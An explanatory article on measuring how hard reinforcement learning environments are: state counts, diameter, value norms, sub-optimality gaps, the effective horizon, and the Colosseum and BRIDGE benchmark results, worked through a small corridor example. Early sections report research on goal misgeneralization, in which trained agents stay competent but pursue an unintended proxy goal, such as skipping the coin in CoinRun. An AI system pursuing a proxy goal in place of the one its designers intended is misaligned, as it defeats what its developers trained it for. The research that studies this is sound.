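# Measuring how hard a reinforcement learning environment is, and whether its results generalize

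## What makes an environment hard, and what is supposed to carry over?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns it a reward. Researchers often study it in small artificial worlds, such as mazes and platform games, where training takes little computation and the experimenter controls every detail. They use the results to draw conclusions about trained programs in general, such as how they handle unfamiliar situations, which training method works best, and whether a program keeps pursuing the goal its designers intended. These conclusions are more useful if we know how hard the small world was and whether the results would hold in a harder one. Researchers can measure hardness by counting the situations that may arise, by working out how far ahead the program has to look or how much information is hidden from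 it, or by examining which programs succeeded at which tasks.

### Agents, environments and levels

The program that learns is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the interaction as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives the environment's state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and the new state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one play of a game, and the return is the total reward over the episode (many versions give later rewards less weight). Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

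The formal name for such an environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an online introduction to the field, lists its five components as the states, the actions, the reward function, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that still matters. Often the agent receives only an observation, which can omit part of the state.

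Many environments come in a large number of versions, called levels, such as different maze layouts. Each level on its own is an ordinary MDP. Researchers draw separate sets of levels for training and testing, either from the same distribution or from different ones. If an agent is tested on the levels it trained on, a high score may only show that it has memorized them.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) objected that the most common benchmarks of the time trained and tested agents on the same environments, and they built a game called CoinRun to address this. The agent controls a character who starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right, avoiding fixed and moving obstacles that kill on contact. Collecting the coin gives a fixed positive reward, the only one in the game. A level ends when the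 character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. A good agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. A program generates each level from a numeric seed, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited.

### Failing to act well and pursuing the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles to the end of the level, but they often skipped the coin on the way.

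This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent stays competent on new levels but pursues an unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues contrast it with a capability generalization failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible in the new setting. In the original CoinRun, the coin was at the far right, so testing on new levels of the same kind could not have revealed the problem.

Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it came from a reward-seeker, averaged over many possible rewards, with how probable it would be under an arbitrary policy with no goal. If the agent scores badly and the goal-seeking explanation fits better on average, they count the case as goal misgeneralization. In a small gridworld (a board of squares on which the agent moves), they could calculate both. A path to the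 goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-seeker, while a path from a policy that had memorized one route, and got stuck when the start moved, had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun they looked at the behaviour and proposed a goal that would explain it.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it there much faster than learning from scratch. Otherwise, they call it a capability failure. They produced both kinds of failure in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a capability failure. When they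 replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still navigated well but followed the bot and was penalized repeatedly, which was goal misgeneralization.

### Three meanings of "hard"

An environment can be hard to learn, meaning that an algorithm needs a lot of experience to find a good policy even on the levels it trains on. The usual measure is sample complexity, the number of environment steps needed to reach a stated performance threshold. The classic case is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. To get the first reward, a key, the player has to climb down ladders and a rope, jump over a skull and climb up again. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, point out that the probabilities of getting through each stage multiply together, so random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps.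 The game is the same each time, so unfamiliar levels are not the source of the difficulty.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, attribute this kind of difficulty to rewards that are sparse (many correct actions must come before any reward) or deceptive (following the reward leads into a dead end). They had a standard algorithm control a simulated robot arm and rewarded it only for putting an object on the right shelf. After a billion frames, it had not received any reward.

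How hard an environment is to learn also depends on what the algorithm is allowed to do. Salimans and Chen studied a toy cliff walk in which the agent must make N correct moves in a row, and any wrong move sends it back to the start. Random play needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to find the reward. If the agent instead starts near the end of a recorded demonstration, and starts earlier as it improves, the number of steps needed grows only with the square of N. *Montezuma's Revenge* has also become easier, but Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, still list it as a standard benchmark for exploration. Their method saves and restores game states, and it reaches a mean score of 196,312, against 43,791 for the method of Ecoffet and colleagues. Finding high-scoring routes now takes them far less work than turning those routes into a reliable policy. Lintunen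 and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, also report some of their largest gains on this game, with an agent that learns from one continuous stream of play. A description of an environment as hard to learn is therefore incomplete without the algorithm and its access to the simulator.

An environment can also be hard because it requires generalizing, which means acting well on unseen levels given what the training levels reveal. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, built a guessing game that isolates this difficulty. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses its category until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. When an agent trained with a standard algorithm guesses wrong on a new picture, it repeats the same guess. A variant that works down its list of candidates does better on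 new pictures, but the two perform identically in training, so training performance doesn't show which one generalizes better. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) tests agents on sliding-tile puzzles made from pictures, and agents trained on up to 100 pictures had a success rate near zero on pictures they had not seen.

Finally, an environment can be ambiguous about which goal it rewards. In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent had learned the task and could navigate new mazes, but nothing in the training mazes indicated whether colour or shape earned the reward, and more training in the same mazes would not have resolved the ambiguity.

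*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this ambiguity exactly. A proxy goal calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, but very different behaviour in some new situations. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen margin. Alpha is the share of training levels that are distinguishing. When alpha is zero, an agent can follow the proxy goal throughout training without losing anything. Alpha is a property of the levels and the two goals, and it can't be used to predict how many steps the agent will need to learn.

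### Skill, goal and finding

A harder setting is one that exceeds the training environment on some named measure, such as task length or the amount of hidden information. When people say a result "carries over" to a harder setting, they may mean the agent's skill, the goal it pursues, or the researcher's finding.

Skill is the most familiar of these, and it can fail to carry over even when the new task is no harder. Cobbe and colleagues note that agents that have mastered ten levels of a video game often fail catastrophically on the eleventh.

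A goal can also carry over, whether or not anyone intended it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach particular coloured shapes in small mazes and then let them choose between pairs of objects. For each agent, they used some of the pairs to fit a score for each object. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were stable enough to predict, though the training did not require this.

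A finding is a claim about methods or agents, for example that training method A beats training method B. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that, in their gridworlds, methods that continually select levels on which the agent falls far short of the best possible score were less prone to goal misgeneralization than standard training on randomly drawn levels. Researchers usually hope that such a finding holds in other environments. When OpenAI released CoinRun, it said in its announcement, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, that it believed the lessons "will apply in more complex settings". There was some support for this, since agents also overfitted in a larger and harder version of the game and in a set of random mazes. But OpenAI left the relationship between an environment's complexity and the number of levels an agent needs for future research.

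Findings sometimes fail to carry over, even between two mazes. Langosco and colleagues' agent usually chose a yellow gem over a line, going by colour rather than shape. Brown and Young later found that shape tends to matter more than colour. They used twelve different training goals, while the earlier result comes from a single pair of objects and may be specific to that line and gem. Neither maze is obviously harder, which suggests that difficulty is only one of the things that can stop a finding from carrying over.

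A finding about which training method is better can also carry over to a new game when the agents' skill does not, and vice versa. Method A may still beat method B in a harder game where agents trained with either method mostly fail, and an agent may keep its skill in a game where the ranking of the methods flips.

### A corridor with a coin

Each measure can be worked through by hand in a much smaller environment, a corridor of 21 cells. The agent starts in the middle cell and has 10 steps, each of them left or right. A coin, which the agent can see, lies at one end, and reaching it gives a reward of 1, the only reward available. Both ends are 10 steps away, so after a single step in the wrong direction the agent can no longer reach the coin. The state consists of the agent's cell, the coin's position and the number of steps left. There are two levels, one with the coin on the right and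 one with the coin on the left. The coin is always on the right in training but may be at either end in testing.

The policies "go right" and "go to the coin" both get a perfect return in training. When the coin is on the left, "go right" gets 0 and "go to the coin" gets 1, so this level is a distinguishing level for the proxy goal of reaching the right-hand end. Alpha is zero because the level never occurs in training.

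The three kinds of difficulty respond to different changes here. Random play finds the coin only by making 10 correct moves in a row, which has a 1 in 2¹⁰ (1 in 1,024) chance of happening. In a corridor of 41 cells with 20 steps, the chance drops to about one in a million. This makes learning far harder for an agent that explores at random but does not change the ambiguity. If we keep the short corridor and put the coin on the left in half of the training episodes, random play still succeeds once in 1,024 episodes, but "go right" earns only 0.5 on average, so the two goals now earn different training rewards. Repainting the walls for testing in patterns the agent has never seen changes neither the odds of random success nor alpha, but an agent that learned from a few patterns might no longer recognize the coin.

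The corridor example shows where ambiguity comes from, but it is too simple to show competence well. In the corridor, an agent that heads for the right-hand end behaves identically to one that presses "right" whatever it sees, whereas in CoinRun the agent has to dodge and jump to make progress. An agent that was never rewarded for going left might also be unable to go left, and then Shah and colleagues would not count its failure as goal misgeneralization.

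For any measure of difficulty, we should ask what it predicts and on what evidence. In the corridor, it might predict how many training steps the agent needs, how far its score falls when the walls change, which way it walks when the coin moves, or whether method A still beats method B at 41 cells. Evidence that a measure predicts one of these is not necessarily evidence that it predicts another. For example, Cobbe and colleagues point out that well-chosen training settings may well speed up learning but are less likely to improve generalization.

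## Does the number of states tell you how hard an environment is?

Counting states is the simplest way to put a number on an environment's difficulty, and theory gives a good reason to try it. The theory is most complete for tabular agents, which keep a separate table entry for every action in every state. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, explain that these exact tables work when the number of states and actions is finite and moderate, while larger problems call for approximations such as neural networks. Filling in one entry gives the agent no direct information about the others, so it may have to visit much of the environment, and a bigger table takes longer to fill.

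### Guarantees that grow with the number of states

A tabular agent can explore systematically by seeking out actions it has not yet tried in each state. R-MAX, a classic algorithm of this kind, treats every untried action as if it led to the highest possible reward. If nothing in the environment is random, R-MAX is guaranteed to learn to play optimally within S × A × H steps, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the episode length (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023, *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*). The bound holds because a single try is enough to learn what an action does in a given state. In each episode, R-MAX either tries something new or already plays optimally, so it needs at most S × A episodes of H steps each.

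The corridor has 21 cells, 2 coin positions and 11 possible values for the number of steps left (ten to zero). That makes 462 combinations, but the agent can reach only 132 of them, because it can't, for example, be eight cells from the middle after two steps. The formulas treat time as a separate factor, which leaves 42 states, or 21 counting only the training level, where the coin is on the right. For that level, the guarantee is 21 states × 2 actions × 10 steps per episode = 420 steps. Random play succeeds once in 1,024 episodes, so it needs about 10,000 steps just to find the coin.

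If the environment is partly random, the agent has to try each action many times. Theorists then usually study regret, the reward an agent misses compared with one that plays optimally from the start. For the worst environments of a given size, no algorithm can keep regret below the order of √(HSAT), where T is the total number of steps. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to match this limit for large T. Their guarantee improves on earlier ones only once T exceeds H³S³A, which is about 148 million steps for the two-level corridor. These formulas describe how the worst case grows with the size of the environment, but they poorly predict how long any particular environment will take.

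### A light that changes nothing

Suppose a light in the corridor is on or off at random at each step. Every state now comes in two versions, so the number of states doubles and √(HSAT) grows by a factor of about 1.4. The coin, the best route and the odds of finding it by random play stay the same. With ten such lights, there are 1,024 times as many states.

The lights would still slow down a tabular agent, which has a separate entry for each pattern of lights and would have to relearn to go right for each one. An agent that ignored the lights would do as well as before. In the terms of *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021), the lights are exogenous, meaning that the agent can't control them and they don't affect what it can control. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) compares guarantees with and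 without knowing which parts of the state are exogenous. If the state has d parts with S possible values each, the standard guarantee on the number of samples needed grows with a power of Sᵈ. If we tell the algorithm which k parts matter, it grows only with a power of Sᵏ.

Coverability is a measure that does not change when irrelevant lights are added to an environment. It is roughly how well a single collection of experience could cover the states that different policies visit. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that coverability stays the same when we add exogenous noise, such as these lights, or replace the environment's states with richer observations.

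### Reaching states and choosing well

In *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Conserva and Rauber split the difficulty of a finite MDP into visitation complexity, the difficulty of reaching all the states, and estimation complexity, the difficulty of working out a good policy from the samples collected. The number of states doesn't separate the two, and theorists have proposed finer measures that mostly capture one or the other.

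The diameter measures visitation complexity. For every pair of states s and s′, we take the policy that gets from s to s′ fastest and note how many steps it needs on average. The diameter is the largest of these numbers:

D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of T(s → s′ | π)

If we ignore the time limit, the longest trip in the corridor is from one end to the other, so D is 20. If half of all steps failed because the floor was slippery, D would be 40. The diameter does not depend on the rewards, so it can't reflect how hard it is to tell good actions from bad ones.

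The environmental value norm is meant to capture estimation complexity. Write V\*(s′) for the return an agent can expect from state s′ if it plays optimally from there. The norm is the largest standard deviation of this value over a single step:

C = max over (s, a) of √Var[V\*(s′)]

Here s′ is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. If a step onto ice leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, the norm is at least 0.5. A high norm means that chance has a large effect on the value of the next state, so the agent needs more samples to judge an action. The norm is zero whenever nothing is random, even if the reward is hard to find. It also leaves out randomness in the reward. If the coin gave a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability instead of always giving 1, an agent would need more tries to learn its average reward, but the norm would not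 change.

Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, use a closely related quantity, Q\*, a variance that also includes the randomness of the reward. Their algorithm has regret of order √(Q\*SAT) plus a term that grows with T only through logarithms, and it doesn't need to know Q\* in advance. They show that Q\* is low in deterministic environments, in those with a single goal and in very random ones, where the agent's choices matter little. The number of states still matters when Q\* is zero, because the remaining term grows with roughly the square of S.

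The sub-optimality gap is also about estimation. It is the return an agent gives up by taking action a once and playing optimally afterwards:

Δ(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

In this formula, Q\*(s, a) is the expected return after that one action (theorists use the same letter for Zanette and Brunskill's variance). Large gaps make bad actions easy to spot, so the usual measure of hardness is the sum of 1/Δ over all actions with a gap above zero. Conserva and Rauber point out a problem with this measure. An action with a gap of 0.01 adds 100 to the sum, but an agent that never learns to avoid it loses almost nothing. An environment with a larger sum may therefore well be easier if the aim is a nearly optimal policy.

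The corridor shows how much these measures can differ. The table covers only the training level, and its gap sum includes only states the agent can reach within an episode.

| Version of the corridor | States | Diameter | Value norm | Sum of 1/Δ | Chance that random play finds the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 cells, 10 steps | 21 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| The same with one light | 42 | 21 | 0 | 20 | 1 in 1,024 |
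| The same with ten lights | 21,504 | 1,043 | 0 | 10,240 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 41 cells, 20 steps | 41 | 40 | 0 | 20 | about 1 in a million |

The diameter rises sharply with ten lights because each combination of position and light pattern counts as a separate state, and to reach a given state the agent has to wait for its pattern to come up. Adding one irrelevant light changes the gap sum as much as doubling the corridor's length, although doubling the length makes the corridor about a thousand times harder for random play. The value norm is the only one of the four measures that the lights don't change, but it is zero in every row.

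Theorists have tried to combine these measures. Conserva and Rauber describe one combination, the gap-visitation complexity, which weights each gap by how often a policy can reach that state. It applies only to episodes of fixed length, and there is no efficient way to compute it. More recently, *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025) combines gaps and variances in one bound. It also shows that any such bound must include a separate variance term for each state and time step, even for states that are hard to visit.

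### The Colosseum experiments

Conserva and Rauber also tested the measures with Colosseum, a software package they built. It contains eight families of small environments, such as grid worlds, a taxi that picks up passengers, and a chain of states with a large reward at the far end. In the first experiment, they varied one property at a time in five of the families. For each version, they tuned a strong tabular agent and used its regret as a stand-in for the true difficulty.

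Adding states affected regret very differently in different families of environments. In an empty grid world, regret grew faster than the number of states. In episodic versions of FrozenLake, a slippery grid with holes, it grew more slowly. In DeepSea, the agent moves down one row per step, to the left or right, and a single wrong move puts the large reward out of reach. Regret there hardly changed as the environment grew, but when random moves replaced some of the agent's own, it grew almost in proportion to the number of states. The finer measures did not track regret closely as random moves became more frequent in the empty grid world. The diameter rose faster than regret, and the value norm fell even though regret was rising.

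For the second experiment, Conserva and Rauber built a benchmark of 20 environments in each of four settings. The settings differed in whether play was divided into episodes and whether random moves interfered. They chose environments with a diameter below 100 and a value norm below 3.5, spread as widely as possible on both measures. They ran five tabular agents for up to 500,000 steps or ten minutes, with 20 repetitions each. On their scale, a regret of 0 is optimal play and 1 is the worst possible.

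The link between the measures and performance was clearest for UCRL2, an agent that plans with an optimistic model of the environment. In the setting with random moves and no episodes, it had the lowest average regret (0.17, against 0.59 and 0.85 for the other two agents), and its regret was higher where the diameter and value norm were higher. Regret for the other two agents, posterior sampling and Q-learning, seemed to vary more with the value norm than with the diameter. But posterior sampling often ran out of time before it had explored properly, so its results are little guide to how hard the environments are. Conserva and Rauber found these patterns by looking at plots, which is weaker evidence than a prediction tested on new environments.

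The choice of agent could matter more than either the diameter or the value norm. In one environment made of connected rooms, Q-learning had a regret of 0.01 and UCRL2 had 0.78, even though both measures were identical for the two agents. Part of the reason is that UCRL2 is slow to compute and hit the time limit in all 20 runs.

Conserva and Rauber then tested four neural-network agents on non-tabular versions of the benchmark. Instead of a table index, these agents received a list of numbers that identified the state, such as grid coordinates. Harder environments again tended to produce higher regret. The diameter had more effect on the best agent, DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm (one that trains a neural network), while the value norm had more effect on the other three. Conserva and Rauber took these results as a sign that the tabular measures are also useful outside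 the tabular setting. The test was an easy one, because the input identified the exact state and, as Laidlaw and colleagues note, the environments had fewer than a thousand states.

### The same states, shown as pictures

*On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (Conserva, Sasso and Rauber, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, reached a much less favourable conclusion. The researchers built a package, Pharos, that let them change what the agent sees while keeping the environment fixed. They used two kinds of small grid with fewer than 100 states, and versions of the Atari games *Freeway* and *Breakout* with millions of states. DQN received either a picture or a list of numbers describing the state.

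On a four-by-four frozen lake without added randomness, DQN got an average return of 0.98 when given numbers and 0.00 when given a picture. In *Breakout*, it did better with pictures, and in one version it scored about 50 with pictures and 34 with numbers. The states, actions, rewards and transitions were the same in each comparison, so no measure computed from them could have predicted the difference.

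Conserva and colleagues also compared DQN with tabular Q-learning, which did much better in the small grids. DQN did better in the large games, and tabular Q-learning did not solve *Breakout* in the time allowed. We should expect this if the number of states limits tabular agents in particular. A network that has learned to avoid a car in one lane of *Freeway* can use this in the other lanes, whereas a tabular agent has to learn it again for every state.

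They then tried to predict DQN's regret from the diameter, the gaps and the effective horizon (a measure of how far ahead an agent has to look), along with the type of environment and input. A single linear model for all the environments explained only 9% of the variation in regret. Separate models for each type of input explained 30% for pictures and 60% for numbers. Models for a single type of environment explained from 42% for the simple grids to 96% for the frozen lakes. The 96% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model fitted five coefficients to only six frozen-lake variants, each with two kinds of input. The measures may help to rank versions of one game, but this study gives little reason to use them to compare different games. The result is probably not specific to DQN, since its scores correlated at 0.81 with those of PPO, another standard deep algorithm.

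In many environments, the states can't be counted. A robot arm can be in infinitely many positions, so some researchers sample random policies instead and look at their scores. One such measure, policy information capacity, is how much information a network's random weights carry about its score. If the weights make little difference to the score, the task counts as hard. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra tested this measure in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (2026), using simulated arms that had to reach a target and 10,000 random networks per task. The measure rated an arm with two joints as easier than an arm with one, which contradicts both robotics and the results of trained agents. A variant based on optimal behaviour rated sparse rewards as easier than frequent ones. Nkhumise and colleagues suspect the ratings are wrong because random networks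 almost never land in the small region of weights that solves the task. There is still no reliable replacement for the state count outside small, finite environments.

### What a state count is good for

A state count is useful as an upper bound on the number of steps a systematic tabular agent needs. Such an agent can solve the corridor's training level within 420 steps, so if another agent needs a million, the size of the environment is not the reason. For the corridor of 41 cells, the bound rises only to 1,640 steps, while random play would need about 21 million steps to find the coin.

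Deep agents such as PPO and DQN mostly explore at random, so their difficulties often have more to do with the second number. The ceiling also doesn't depend on the reward. If we gave the agent a small reward for every step towards the coin, random exploration would find these rewards almost at once, but the count would still be 21. This is consistent with the weak rank correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues found between the state-count bound and the number of steps deep agents needed (0.26 for PPO and 0.31 for DQN).

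None of these measures can detect an ambiguous goal. On the corridor's training level, the number of states, the diameter, the value norm and the gaps are the same whether the goal is "reach the coin" or "reach the right-hand end". Making the corridor a hundred times as long would not change this.

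## How far ahead does an agent have to look?

Deep agents explore mostly at random, so a measure of how hard an environment is for them should depend on what random actions find. Laidlaw and colleagues built such a measure, the effective horizon. It is roughly the number of steps ahead an agent has to search exhaustively to identify the best next action, if it plays the rest of the episode at random. In their notation, unlike in the regret formulas, H is the effective horizon and T is the length of an episode.

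### What random play reveals

Suppose an agent on the corridor's training level takes one step and then moves at random until the episode ends. It reaches the coin with a probability of 1/2⁹, or 1 in 512, if the first step is to the right, and never if it is to the left. An action's value under the random policy is the expected return from taking that action and then moving at random. Here that value is tiny for a step right and zero for a step left, so an agent that always picks the action with the higher value walks straight to the coin. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024) proves a similar result for a line of five cells with one rewarded goal, where the random policy's values are ordered along the line.

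Acting greedily on the random policy's values is also optimal in many real benchmarks. Laidlaw and colleagues found this in 104 of the 155 environments they checked, about two-thirds. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

### GORP, step by step

Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP) is a simple algorithm that learns in this way. Its two settings are k, the length of the action sequences it tries exhaustively, and m, the number of times it tries each sequence.

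1. GORP lists every sequence of k actions. With A actions to choose from, there are Aᵏ sequences.
2. For each sequence, it plays m episodes that begin with the sequence and continue at random to the end. It averages their returns.
3. It takes the sequence with the highest average and fixes that sequence's first action as its choice for step 1.
4. It repeats the search for step 2, starting each episode with the action it has already fixed, and continues until all T steps have an action.

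Each of the T rounds takes Aᵏ × m episodes of T steps, so the total is T²Aᵏm steps. With k = 1 in the corridor, GORP tries "left" m times and "right" m times. If any episode that began with "right" reaches the coin, GORP fixes "right" and moves on to a search where success is twice as likely.

GORP has no neural network, and in a deterministic environment it outputs only a list of T actions. It still found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN did in more than half of the 155 environments.

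### When random play misleads

Looking one step ahead is not always enough. Suppose the agent gets a consolation prize of 0.75 for going left on its first step, but can then no longer reach the coin. Under random play, going left is now worth 0.75 and going right is still worth 1/512, so GORP with k = 1 goes left. Running more episodes only makes it more likely to make this mistake. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar prize to prove that some environments require a search of the full episode length.

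The remedy is to replace some of the random play with good play. Write Q¹(s, a) for the value of action a in state s under random play. Each round of Q-value iteration then assumes the best available action for one more step:

Qⁱ⁺¹(s, a) = R(s, a) + max over a′ of Qⁱ(s′, a′)

Here R is the immediate reward and s′ is the state that follows. An environment is k-QVI-solvable if every policy that always picks the action with the highest Qᵏ is optimal. The ordinary corridor is 1-QVI-solvable. In the corridor with the prize, the value of going right doubles each round. It is 1/2 at k = 9 and first exceeds 0.75 at k = 10, when it reaches 1, so GORP has to search all ten steps.

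Most of the 155 environments need only a very small k, with exceptions such as a 200-step version of *Breakout*, which needs k = 105.

### The definition and a way to estimate it

For each k, let mₖ be the smallest m with which GORP has at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy. If no m is large enough, mₖ is infinite. The effective horizon is then

Hₖ = k + log_A(mₖ)

H = min over k of Hₖ

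The logarithm converts repeated tries into equivalent steps of search. With two actions, for example, playing each sequence eight times takes as many tries as searching three steps further. With the best choice of k and m, GORP's total of T²Aᵏm becomes T²Aᴴ. In a deterministic environment, H is at most T, because GORP can set k = T and try every sequence once.

The definition gives no way to calculate H, but Laidlaw and colleagues prove an upper bound. If the environment is k-QVI-solvable and has no negative rewards, then

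Hₖ ≤ k + max log_A( Qᵏ(s, a) V\*(s) / Δᵏ(s)² ) + log_A( 6 log(2TAᵏ) )

The maximum covers all time steps, all actions and all states that an optimal policy visits. V\*(s) is again the return under optimal play, and Δᵏ(s) is the difference in Qᵏ between the best action and the next best. The fraction is roughly the number of episodes needed to tell the two actions apart, because the number of samples needed to distinguish two averages grows with the variance and shrinks with the square of the gap. For k = 1, a return between 0 and V\* with an average of Q has a variance of at most Q × V\*.

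The sub-optimality gap, which Conserva and Rauber discuss, assumes that the agent plays optimally after the action. At the start of the corridor, this gap is 1, but it shrinks to 1/512 if the agent plays randomly after the action. An agent that explores at random has to detect the smaller gap, which helps explain why the sum of 1/Δ understated how much harder the longer corridor was.

Similar terms containing "horizon" can mean different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) uses "effective planning horizon" for 1/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ sets how much less later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, this is 100 steps. It is a setting of the learning algorithm, so a researcher can change it without changing the environment. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), "horizon generalization" is about whether agents trained on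 nearby goals can reach distant ones.

### The corridor with two kinds of reward

To estimate H for the corridor, we can set k = 1 and drop the last term of the bound, as Laidlaw and colleagues do in their own examples. The largest value of the fraction comes at the first step. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the coin, then Q = 1/512, V\* = 1 and Δ = 1/512:

H ≈ 1 + log₂( (1/512 × 1) / (1/512)² ) = 1 + log₂ 512 = 10

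Now suppose the agent instead gets one point for every step to the right. A first step to the right is worth 1 point plus an average of 4.5 from nine random steps, so Q = 5.5. A first step to the left is worth 4.5, so Δ = 1. Optimal play earns 10 points:

H ≈ 1 + log₂( 5.5 × 10 / 1² ) = 1 + log₂ 55 ≈ 6.8

If the coin is 50 cells away and the agent has 50 steps, the first estimate becomes 1 + log₂ 2⁴⁹ = 50. With a point per step, Q is 25.5 and V\* is 50, so the second becomes 1 + log₂ 1,275 ≈ 11.3.

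The table compares these estimates with the state-count bound and with an older kind of measure, the effective planning window, W. W is the number of steps ahead an agent has to plan exhaustively if it ignores all later rewards.

| Version of the corridor | State-count bound (S × A × T) | W | Estimated H | T²Aᴴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 cells, 10 steps, coin only | 420 | 10 | 10 | 102,400 |
| The same, one point per step right | 420 | 1 | 6.8 | 11,000 |
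| The same, all points paid at the end | 420 | 10 | 6.8 | 11,000 |
| 101 cells, 50 steps, coin only | 10,100 | 50 | 50 | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| The same, one point per step right | 10,100 | 1 | 11.3 | 6.4 million |

The third row shows that a delayed reward is not necessarily hard to learn from. If the agent gets all its points at the end, the planning window grows to the whole episode. But H stays the same, because random play still earns more after a step to the right. The coin is hard to find because random play almost never gets any reward.

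The estimates are rough. The dropped term would add between 4 and 5 to each, and even without it they can be too high. Calculating directly how often GORP would choose correctly (breaking ties at random) gives an H of about 9 for the short corridor with only the coin and about 3.6 with a point per step. T²Aᴴ can also overstate the number of steps needed in the hardest cases. Trying half of all possible action sequences in the short corridor takes only 5,120 steps. The figure in the table is 20 times as high because GORP repeats its search at every step.

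Rewarding the agent for steps lowers H but leaves alpha at zero, because every step to the right in training is also a step towards the coin.

### The BRIDGE comparison

The 155 environments make up BRIDGE, a dataset that Laidlaw and colleagues assembled to compare theoretical bounds with the results of deep agents. It contains 67 environments based on Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of games with generated levels, including a version of CoinRun) and 33 gridworlds from MiniGrid. All are deterministic. To compute the bounds for each one, the researchers used a program to list every reachable state and record where each action leads and what reward it earns.

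To make this possible, Laidlaw and colleagues had to simplify the games. Episodes last between 10 and 200 steps, and in most Atari games the agent acts only twice per second of play. Episodes of *Montezuma's Revenge* last 15 steps, because 10 were too few to get any reward and 20 produced too many states. The bound on its effective horizon is 8.2, which corresponds to more than four trillion steps because the game has 18 possible actions. H is an exponent on the number of actions, so comparing it across games with different numbers of actions can be misleading.

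They trained PPO and DQN for up to five million steps in each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of them and DQN in 117. They then tested how well five bounds predicted these results. Three were the state-count bound, the planning window and the effective horizon. The fourth was a worst-case bound, based on trying half of all action sequences. The fifth was based on the covering length, L, which is the number of random episodes needed for a 50% chance of having tried every action in every state.

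The table gives the PPO figure first and the DQN figure second. The rank correlation measures how well the bound orders the environments by difficulty, counting only those the agent solved. The median ratio is how many times too high or too low the bound typically was. AUROC is the chance that the bound is higher for a random unsolved environment than for a random solved one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy is the share of environments that the best possible cut-off correctly classifies as solved or unsolved.

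| Predictor | Rank correlation | Median ratio | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, T⌈Aᵀ/2⌉ | 0.24 / 0.15 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ / 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.57 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.76 |
| Covering length, TL | 0.35 / 0.27 | 6.3 million / 3.9 million | 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.72 / 0.85 |
| Planning window, T²Aᵂ | 0.69 / 0.58 | 110,000 / 80,000 | 0.78 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| State count, SAT | 0.26 / 0.31 | 20 / 31 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.67 / 0.77 |
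| Effective horizon, T²Aᴴ | 0.81 / 0.74 | 31 / 67 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| The other deep algorithm's results | 0.77 / 0.77 | 2.3 / 2.3 | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.85 / 0.99 |
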